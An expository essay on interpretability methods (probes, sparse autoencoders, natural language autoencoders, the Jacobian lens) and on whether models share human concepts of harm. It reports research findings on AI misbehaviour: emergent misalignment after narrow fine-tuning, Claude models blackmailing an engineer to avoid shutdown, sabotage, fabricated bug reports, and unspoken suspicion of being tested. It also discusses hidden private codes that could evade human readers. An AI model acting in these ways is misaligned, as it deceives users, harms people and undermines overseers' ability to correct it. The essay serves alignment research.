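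In a later reply to a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth agreed that an AI would not use the concept "easy to understand" as people do. He thought it might still form the concept to predict people, but he was not confident. Another commenter made the same argument about human values. If an AI represented those values, researchers could refer to that representation when specifying a goal, but having the representation would not make the AI share them.

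Wentworth's view would gain support if a reflective concept had a short translation that kept working as systems became more capable and met unfamiliar situations, especially if those systems had learned little from human text. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if translations grew longer or failed as capability increased, with reflective concepts failing well before physical ones. Finding "electron" or "tree" inside an AI would not settle the disagreement, because both men expect it. Sensible answers to human questions would not settle it either, because the quantum-field AI could also give them.

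Researchers would also have to check a translation in both directions. When one reader cited recognisable features in Claude and GPT-4 as evidence for Wentworth's view, the GPT-4 study's first author replied that such features often look clearer than they are. A neuron in GPT-2 seemed to respond to the word "stop", but most uses of the word did not activate it, and it turned out to respond to "don't stop" and "won't stop".

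## Translating a model's internal states into human language

To find out whether a model has a concept such as "electron" or "diamond", researchers need tools that translate activations into something people can read. Each tool has a limited vocabulary, which may consist of labels that somebody chose, a list of learned features or the words of a language. If a concept is outside that vocabulary, the tool omits it or substitutes the nearest available term, and the reader may not notice.

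### Probes

The simplest of these tools is the linear probe. It calculates the probability that an activation h has some property as

P(yes | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b to fit labelled examples. If w is (2, −1) and b is 0, the activation (1, 0.5) gets a probability of about 0.82.

A probe shows only whether its labels can be predicted from a model's internal states. For example, if a model groups robins, bats and aeroplanes together as things that fly, a probe trained to separate robins and sparrows from dogs and cars will seem to have found the concept "bird" until somebody tests it on a bat.

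*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this reliance on labels skews the field's picture of what models contain. Researchers usually search for human concepts, such as truthfulness, sentiment or refusal, so their successes don't show how many other distinctions a model makes.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a long list:

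ĥ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with a length of 1, and fᵢ is the feature's strength, which is never negative. In a common version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of many features at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The list of features can be much longer than the activation because only a few are active at a time. People or another language model then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

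The penalty affects which features the SAE finds. Suppose a model represents "red" along one direction and "car" along another, so a red car has the activation (1, 1).

| Feature directions used | Reconstruction of the red car | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| "red" (1, 0) and "car" (0, 1) | 1 × "red" + 1 × "car" | 2 |
| "red car" (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 × "red car" | 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has the lower penalty. So if red cars are common and the list has room, training may create a feature for them, even if the model itself handles colour and object separately.

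The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only those weights. SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features between runs. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features varied more than those trained with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

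The language model was the same in every run, so its concepts stayed the same and only the SAE's way of dividing them changed. An SAE's feature list is therefore poor evidence of a model's "true" concepts. A feature found in only one run need not be an error, since two SAEs may learn different subsets of a larger set of features. Features that recur across runs are better candidates, but the sparsity penalty might produce the same artificial feature every time.

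A feature may also correlate with an understandable property of the input but have little causal effect on the model's computation. Pierucci and colleagues cite Menon and colleagues, who found such SAE features in experiments on formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). Researchers therefore also change a feature's strength and check whether the model's output changes.

### Natural language autoencoders

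A fixed list of features can't easily express a thought such as "the user is probably a Russian speaker writing in English". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), published by Anthropic in May, replaces the list with ordinary text. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. Another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both begin as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation.

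The loss is the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

where z is the verbalizer's text and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. Training adjusts the reconstructor to lower this error and rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to low error. To make the result easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variance explained,

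1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received an activation of this kind as input. So in the first stage of training, Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and described what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions. The reconstructed activations explained about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the originals. The second stage trained only on the reconstruction error and raised this share to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

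Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether editing the verbalizer's text could change what the model writes. One test used a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 usually ends the second line with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit at the line break. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that text. They rebuilt one activation from the original text and another from the edited text, then added a multiple of the difference between them to the model's activation at the line break. In one case, the model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

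This worked about half the time. Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The partial success shows the description was connected to something the model used, but the edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

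Another experiment avoided that problem. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's internal state, then steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This produced more odd answers than steering with random vectors did. The edited text didn't name any particular answer, so this is better evidence that the description captured something about the situation. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

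The verbalizer's descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model has read. Its description of a passage on Korean history contained the false claim that the passage named a chronicle called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

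The descriptions are still useful for generating hypotheses. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

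Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each reply and flagged the reply if any description mentioned an evaluation. This method flagged more than 5% of replies on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on seven of those 10 sets the model never said it suspected a test. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the share of replies flagged. The measure therefore seems to show whether the model's suspicion rises or falls, but it can't show how strong the suspicion is.

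### Why a good reconstruction can mislead

The loss doesn't measure whether a description is true or whether a person would understand it. In early runs without the first stage, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text, yet the share of variance explained still rose, because the two networks were passing information in a form that a reader couldn't understand.

Readable text could hide a private code of the same kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so little of the information depended on exact wording or order. But these changes preserve the words' ordinary meanings, so they might not reveal a word that the two networks consistently use to mean something else. If the networks used "rabbit" for a wider category that includes rabbits, the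 French translation would contain "lapin", and the reconstructor might read it in the same wider sense.

The reconstructor can also supply what the text leaves out. Because it is a copy of the model's own early and middle layers, it can process a description of a situation much as the model processed the situation. Given a description of a rhyming couplet about a carrot that has just reached the end of its first line, the reconstructor might recover the planned rhyme, "rabbit," even though the text never mentions it. The same could happen with a concept for which people have no word. The text would describe the circumstances in which the concept arises, and the reconstructor would rebuild the concept from that description, but the reader would learn only about the circumstances.

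Another difficulty is that in the first stage of training, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its descriptions from the text, without examining the activation. The verbalizer therefore starts by learning what an informed reader would guess about the model, which is closer to the human simulator than to the direct translator discussed by Christiano and colleagues. The second stage rewards information from the activation, but the style of the original descriptions persists throughout training, and nobody knows how much of their content does too.

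Independent checks reduce these worries for particular claims. The discovery of the faulty training data did this for the Russian replies. Such checks work best when the description uses a concept that researchers already know how to test.

### The Jacobian lens

For each word or word piece in a model's vocabulary, the Jacobian lens finds the direction in the activations that tends to make the model produce it now or later. Anthropic's researchers introduced the method in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

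To find these directions, they measure how a tiny change in an activation affects the model's final layer. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 5 points per unit in one context and by 1 in another, and lowers it by 3 in a third. The average effect is 1, so the direction has a mild general tendency to make the model say "spider". The lens calculates such averages for all directions at once:

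J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

where h is the activation at a middle layer, h_final is the activation at the last layer for the same or a later token, and the average covers 1,000 texts. To read an activation, the lens calculates

softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the table the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores, norm is a rescaling step and softmax is the formula that turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to think about citrus fruits, for example, the list included "orange" and "lemon".

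At any one time, only about 25 of the lens's word directions are clearly active. After subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain, they together account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. *J-Space* (2026), an article that reproduces part of the work on an open model, warns against reading this as 10% of the model's dimensions or of its information. It means that most of the variation between activations lies outside the few word directions active at that moment.

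The part of a concept's representation that is made up of word directions is small, but it has a large effect on the model's reports about its own state. Researchers split Sonnet 4.5's representations of various concepts into this part and a remainder, and this part held only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and to name it. Before it answered, they replaced the item's representation with that of another item in the category.

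| What the researchers exchanged | Trials in which the new item reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept made up of word directions | 59% |
| The remainder of the concept | 5% |

A natural language autoencoder's description could also account for 80% of the variance and still miss a component as small as this one, so the share of variance explained is a poor guide to how much of the important content the description contains.

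A model can use information that never appears in the lens. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. Similarly, a model can break lines in the right places without the character count appearing in the lens, though the count does appear when the model is told to count characters silently. Someone who used only the lens, and only on ordinary text, would conclude that the model wasn't tracking line length, but the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found a detailed internal representation of it.

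The lens can only label concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". The list also doesn't show how its words are related, so "dog", "man" and "bite" could describe a dog biting a man or a man biting a dog. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, which they suggest may come from noise in the method, concepts that need several tokens, or real content that people fail to recognise. The last would be a case of ontology mismatch, but the lens can't distinguish it from the other two.

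The paper suggests that a language model's workspace may consist mainly of words because the model can only produce words. But the method searched only for directions linked to words, so it could not have found a non-verbal counterpart. Comparing the lens with SAE features gives a partial check, since SAEs also miss some of what a model represents. Most SAE features lie outside the word directions, and these mostly track grammar and other low-level details.

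**Criticisms and replications.** The paper compares the active word directions to the "global workspace" in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it is available to many parts of the brain at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the theory, welcome the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* But they suspect that 25 is too high as a count of ideas, because several words may describe one thing. Later tests support them. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the lens at once across all the relevant layers, and one or two at any single layer.

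*Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* reports sharper criticism from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. He points out that an older method, the logit lens, already captures much of the same structure, as the paper itself acknowledges. The logit lens leaves out J and applies the final table W directly to earlier activations. Hoel also found no clear division into input, workspace and output layers when he considered open models.

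Results from other models are mixed. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and called the Jacobian lens useful but limited. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tested a much smaller and older model and did not reproduce the results. *J-Space* compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on a 34-layer Gemma model, using a single prompt about the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens may therefore read some concepts earlier, but both lenses can translate them only into the model's existing vocabulary.

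### Teaching people a model's concepts

If no existing word fits a model's concept, people may still be able to learn the concept. Chess is a good place to try this, because players can show they have grasped an idea by finding the right move, without defining the idea. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it did not take its concepts from human games.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players might not have. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with a worse line it had considered, and searched for a direction v that satisfied

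v · h⁺ ≥ v · h⁻

at each step, where h⁺ is an activation from the chosen line and h⁻ one from the worse line. They then kept only directions that passed two tests. A direction had to fit AlphaZero's own games better than human games, which suggested that it was new to people. It also had to be teachable, meaning that an earlier version of AlphaZero could train on example positions and then choose better moves in other positions that involved the concept.

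Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve positions based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and finally tried to solve new ones. All four did better on the final set than on the first, having learned from examples without a name or definition for any concept.

The players' improvement suggests that people can learn some concepts that are missing from human knowledge. Four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with unusual positions. Schut and colleagues had also discarded the concepts that another network could not learn from examples, which made success more likely. The study is therefore weak evidence of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

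In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose creating new words for concepts that human language does not yet name. A useful word would be general enough to apply in many situations but precise enough to convey something that existing words do not. To teach a language model a new word, they add an entry to its vocabulary and train only the vector for that entry on examples of what the word should mean. The model's other weights stay the same, so the word has to draw on distinctions the model can already make. They demonstrated this with one word that controlled the length of replies and another that made replies more varied.

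Length and variety are human concepts, so these tests show that the method can attach a word to a familiar concept, but not that it can reveal an unfamiliar one. In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked models to explain their new words. They checked each explanation by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. Some explanations contained "machine-only synonyms", words that people would consider unrelated but that had a similar effect on the model. A word can therefore affect a model in a way its ordinary meaning doesn't predict. A private code poses the same risk for natural language autoencoders.

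### Concepts that people may be unable to learn

Pierucci and colleagues go further and ask whether a model might use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept at all. They call these xeno-representations. An idea that nobody has thought of yet doesn't count if people can understand it once somebody explains it, so the concepts the grandmasters learned would probably not qualify. In their notation, M is the set of distinctions a model represents and uses, H is the part of M that people can adequately interpret, and

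X = M \ H

is whatever remains. The question is whether X contains anything.

If a model has infinitely many possible internal states, some properties of those states have no finite description. Any description in words, mathematics or computer code is a finite string of symbols, and all such strings can be arranged in one endless numbered list. Each property can be treated as the set of states that have it, and Cantor's theorem implies that there are more such sets than entries in the list.

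The mathematics is correct, but it applies equally to a thermometer whose needle can stop anywhere on a continuous scale. There are more sets of needle positions than finite descriptions. That doesn't mean thermometers have concepts beyond human understanding, because most of the sets are arbitrary and play no role in how the thermometer works. Pierucci and colleagues accept this point for networks. They count a property as a representation only if the model encodes it reliably and uses it, and they say that only experiments can show whether any xeno-representations exist.

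Real networks also have finitely many states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and replace the claim about infinity with one about length. A network with N possible states has 2ᴺ possible properties. We could describe each property by listing its states, but most of the lists would be far too long to write down. A single activation of 4,096 numbers, each 16 bits long, has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible states.

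The finite version of the counting argument has a more important limit, which is that the model can't use most of the properties that people can't describe. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 128 billion bits in total. If the model uses a distinction between internal states, its later layers must respond differently to the states on either side. The weights, plus a short instruction for reading off that response, therefore describe the distinction completely. The vast majority of possible properties have no description that short, so the model can't be using them.

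This doesn't show that people could understand every distinction the model does use. A file of 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes, is a description in the mathematical sense, but nobody could learn a concept by reading it. A person would need a description short enough to grasp, and neither version of the counting argument bears on whether the distinctions a model uses have such descriptions.

Pierucci and colleagues offer only hypothetical examples. In one, a single feature responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "An expectation that turns out to be wrong" covers all four cases, but the model might be tracking something more specific. In a second example, a model treats several apparently unrelated internal states as interchangeable. Researchers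 can confirm this by swapping the states, but they can't find what the states have in common.

One proposal for finding real cases of ontology mismatch is to look for internal structures that recur across many contexts and consistently change the model's behaviour when researchers alter them, but for which every description is weak or unstable. Researchers could identify such a structure by its position in the activations and its effects, and monitor it before anyone knew what it meant.

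The last condition is the hardest to interpret. A feature may be hard to describe because it is foreign to people, because an SAE has merged two ordinary concepts, or because nobody has yet thought of the right words. Repeating the search with different random seeds and methods would help rule out the second explanation. The third is harder to rule out, because other researchers might succeed where one group failed. A stronger test, modeled on the chess study, would check whether people can learn from examples to predict when the feature becomes active. If they could predict this in new cases, they would have acquired at least part of the concept, even without a word for it.

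## Whether models share human concepts of good and harm

A model can have a feature that responds to harm and still do harm. Developers who want a model to behave well rely on three separate claims about it:

- The model has a concept of harm that covers roughly what people call harm.
- Training has made the model's conduct depend on that concept.
- The concept still picks out the right cases in situations unlike those in training.

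### Shared concepts without shared aims

A model with an accurate concept of harm could use it to avoid harm, to cause it, or only to predict what people will object to. Similarly, two chess players can see a board in the same terms, such as material advantage and the safety of each king, while each tries to make the other lose. Suppose graders penalise cheating when they notice it but reward the results when they don't. Training would then favour a model that accurately predicts what the graders dislike and cheats where they won't look.

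The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns which concepts a model has, not what it does with them. Wentworth thinks the things people value are probably natural abstractions, but he is less sure that "human values" is one. A person's health affects many things that an observer might see, so different minds have reason to keep track of it. But how much one person's health should count against another's freedom shows up only in what people say and do. A language model learns from a great deal of what people say, so it may form a usable concept of human values even if other minds would not. The pointers problem would remain, because the model's goal would still have to refer to the valued things rather than to evidence of them.

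An experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that detecting harm and acting on it involve different parts of a model. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature to steer the model's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back up to 93%. These preliminary results suggest that suppressing a single feature can break the link between recognising harm and withholding an answer.

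### Concepts before values

Shared concepts may still be necessary for shared values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes the person knows what a bike lane is might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

The argument concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works out what people want from what they do. It looks for a reward function R, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, that would explain the person's path ζ:

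P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) · P(R)

The standard method assumes that the person knows what each action leads to. Rane and colleagues instead infer R together with T̃, the person's own simplified picture of the situation:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

In their main example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but she can only reach the bakery through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. Suppose an observer initially thinks either preference is equally likely, and expects a person who knows both routes to choose their favourite 95% of the time. If the observer assumes that Alice knows the building is unlocked, her walk to the restaurant makes it 95% likely that she prefers fast food. If the observer thinks there is an even chance that she doesn't know, the probability falls to 65%, because someone who knows only one route will take it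 whatever they prefer.

Rane and colleagues tested both methods on simulated walkers in small grids where some obstacles had gaps. In the hardest case, the walker preferred a pink goal but did not realise that the gaps were passable, so it reached that goal in only one of three grids. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred the other goal, while the joint method inferred the preference correctly. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70% got this case right, and 98–99% got each of the other three cases right.

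They also calculated how much the standard method's mistake could cost. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap in total reward between the two methods is at most

γ · d / (1 − γ)²

where γ is how much each step's reward counts relative to the step before, and d is the largest difference between what an action really leads to and what the person expects. With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.1, the limit is 9, when the greatest possible total is 10. A small misunderstanding could therefore cost nearly everything, though in most cases it will cost less.

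The experiment covers only an easy kind of mismatch. The observer already had the distinction that the walker missed, and the researchers had hand-coded both possible views of the grid. A machine with no concept of a bike lane could not consider whether the person knew about it. In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane and colleagues extend the argument from this method to AI alignment in general. But if they are right, shared concepts are only a precondition for shared values, and the two chess players already meet it.

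### Emergent misalignment

Some of the best-known evidence about models' concepts of bad conduct comes from a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that nobody had asked for. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

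Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the same flawed code mostly didn't either when the user had requested it for a security course. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the change.

People would connect a flawed program with advice to commit violence mainly because both are bad to give someone. If training a model on one makes it more likely to produce the other, the model may connect them in the same way. One explanation is that the model treats its training examples as evidence about the kind of character speaking. Suppose it starts with a 99% probability that the speaker is careful and a 1% probability that the speaker is malicious. A careful programmer leaves a flaw in 1% of answers and a malicious one in 50%. By Bayes' rule, one flawed answer raises the probability of malice to about 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user has asked for flawed code,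 both characters would supply it, so the examples don't help distinguish them. Training need not perform this calculation, but it illustrates why the user's request would matter.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, added each to the original model's activations, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned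 models.

Reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer, had a similar effect on OpenAI's o3-mini when the score rewarded bad advice. Because a score carries far less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues suggest that training drew on a representation the model already had. Some of the models trained this way mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

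Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models. Adding a single feature to an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf looked for a reckless character in Qwen2.5-14B before any fine-tuning to make it misbehave. He ran the model on identical answers after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Since the answers were the same, any difference in the activations reflected the model's representation of the speaker. The differences lay along similar directions in four unrelated subject areas, with an average overlap of 0.513, compared with about 0.0008 for random directions.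 Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

This is evidence about internal representations, but it has two weaknesses. The model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the intervention may have blocked learning altogether instead of only preventing the model from generalising. When Nadaf fine-tuned the same model on flawed code, the educational version produced more misaligned answers (4.5–8.0%) than the ordinary version (1.8–5.2%), the opposite of what Betley and colleagues found.

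### One concept or several

A feature that represents a villain differs from a concept of harm. A novelist can write a convincing poisoner without coming to believe that poisoning is acceptable. Fine-tuning might likewise strengthen a malicious character without changing the model's concept of harm. If so, emergent misalignment would show both that a model groups many kinds of bad conduct together and that training can easily make it do things it still represents as harmful.

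Different kinds of bad behavior are linked in these models, but no single switch between good and bad controls them all. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase them. Models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on flawed code were more likely to talk about control or violate privacy, and those fine-tuned on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

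Domingues and colleagues measured this variation in eight open models, each fine-tuned separately on 13 datasets. They tested eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and abuse, on subjects outside the training data, and scored each change as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards. If deceptive answers rise from 50% to 70%, Δ is 0.4. If a single switch were responsible, two models with the same overall level of misalignment should misbehave in the same ways. In 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions, the behaviour that differed most typically differed by 0.28. Sampling error alone would produce about 0.07. Flawed code, on average, left the score on the eight questions at zero but raised discrimination by 0.18.

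Those eight questions did correlate well (0.84) with the average change across behaviours, so some common factor may exist alongside the more specific ones. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) adds some support for this. It compared models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice by giving all three the same pairs of good and bad answers. Each model shifted towards the bad answer in nine of ten pairs kept for validation, although the medical model had written all the bad answers. These results concern only behaviour, and a common factor in behaviour could have several causes inside the model.

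Several explanations do not assume that the model has a concept of bad conduct. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that erosion is not the whole explanation. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training and was not broadly misaligned beforehand, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) mentions a geometric account based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Strengthening one feature might then strengthen its neighbours, even unrelated ones.

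*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This suggests that the pattern depends on structure already in the model, but that structure could come from either a shared concept or an accident of geometry. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because researchers have tested the explanations on different models and data.

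### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

Good conduct can also spread from narrow training. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on flawed code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Afterward, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well. But both reversed a recent change to the model, which may be easier than instilling good conduct in the first place.

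In fictional tests, Anthropic's earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged a rival's work or framed someone for a crime. To try to correct this, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of conversations and measured how often it did such things.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
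|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row, a user asks whether to break a rule or get around oversight for a reasonable purpose, and the AI gives careful advice. The AI takes no action, so these conversations differ much more from the test than the others do. But the model trained on them also did best on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test improved behaviour on the test without improving it as much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. However, it misbehaved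 far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

The advice worked mainly because of how the researchers prepared it. Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good conduct can work better than showing examples of it. But the rewriting may also have improved the replies in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teaching reasons.

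In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

All of these results concern behaviour. Training on advice could improve a model's actions because both draw on one concept of wrongdoing, but it could also do so by strengthening a character called Claude who behaves well. Two other findings suggest that character matters. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so a model can learn a set of principles without fully adopting them.

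### Reflections that nobody asks for

An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* links a change in behavior to particular internal states. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 at a random point in each of 10,000 tasks, then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and a reply that applied principles from the constitution to the task. They trained the model only to produce these replies, not to do the tasks differently.

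Nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect during the two tests. One test placed it in 27 transcripts in which an AI had failed to find a software bug and made one up, then had it write a progress report. The other put it in 100 role-plays as a professional with hidden instructions to deceive the user. A language model scored the replies from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest).

| | Made-up bugs | Hidden instructions |
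|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| After training, with ethical word directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Before training, with the same directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |

The directions in the last two rows come from the Jacobian lens, which finds directions that make a model more likely to say particular words. After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more prominent in the lens while the model was still reading the prompt. Removing their directions undid most of the improvement on the made-up bugs and about half of it on the hidden instructions. Removing them also made the untrained model less honest on the hidden instructions, so part of that effect is unrelated to the new training.

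The model became more honest through representations connected with words for honesty, and it lost much of the gain without them. This is better evidence than test scores alone that training can tie a model's conduct to a concept. But the researchers chose the ethical words from a longer list, and a direction that makes a model say "honest" may not cover everything people mean by honesty.

### Unfamiliar situations

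A model's good behavior in training can be consistent with several concepts. An AI assistant that refuses to read an employee's private messages might be protecting privacy or following the employer's policy, and the difference appears only when the employer orders it to read them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing different intended values, then gave them the same alignment fine-tuning. The models adopted different values in new situations, which shows that earlier training documents can affect what a model learns from the same examples.

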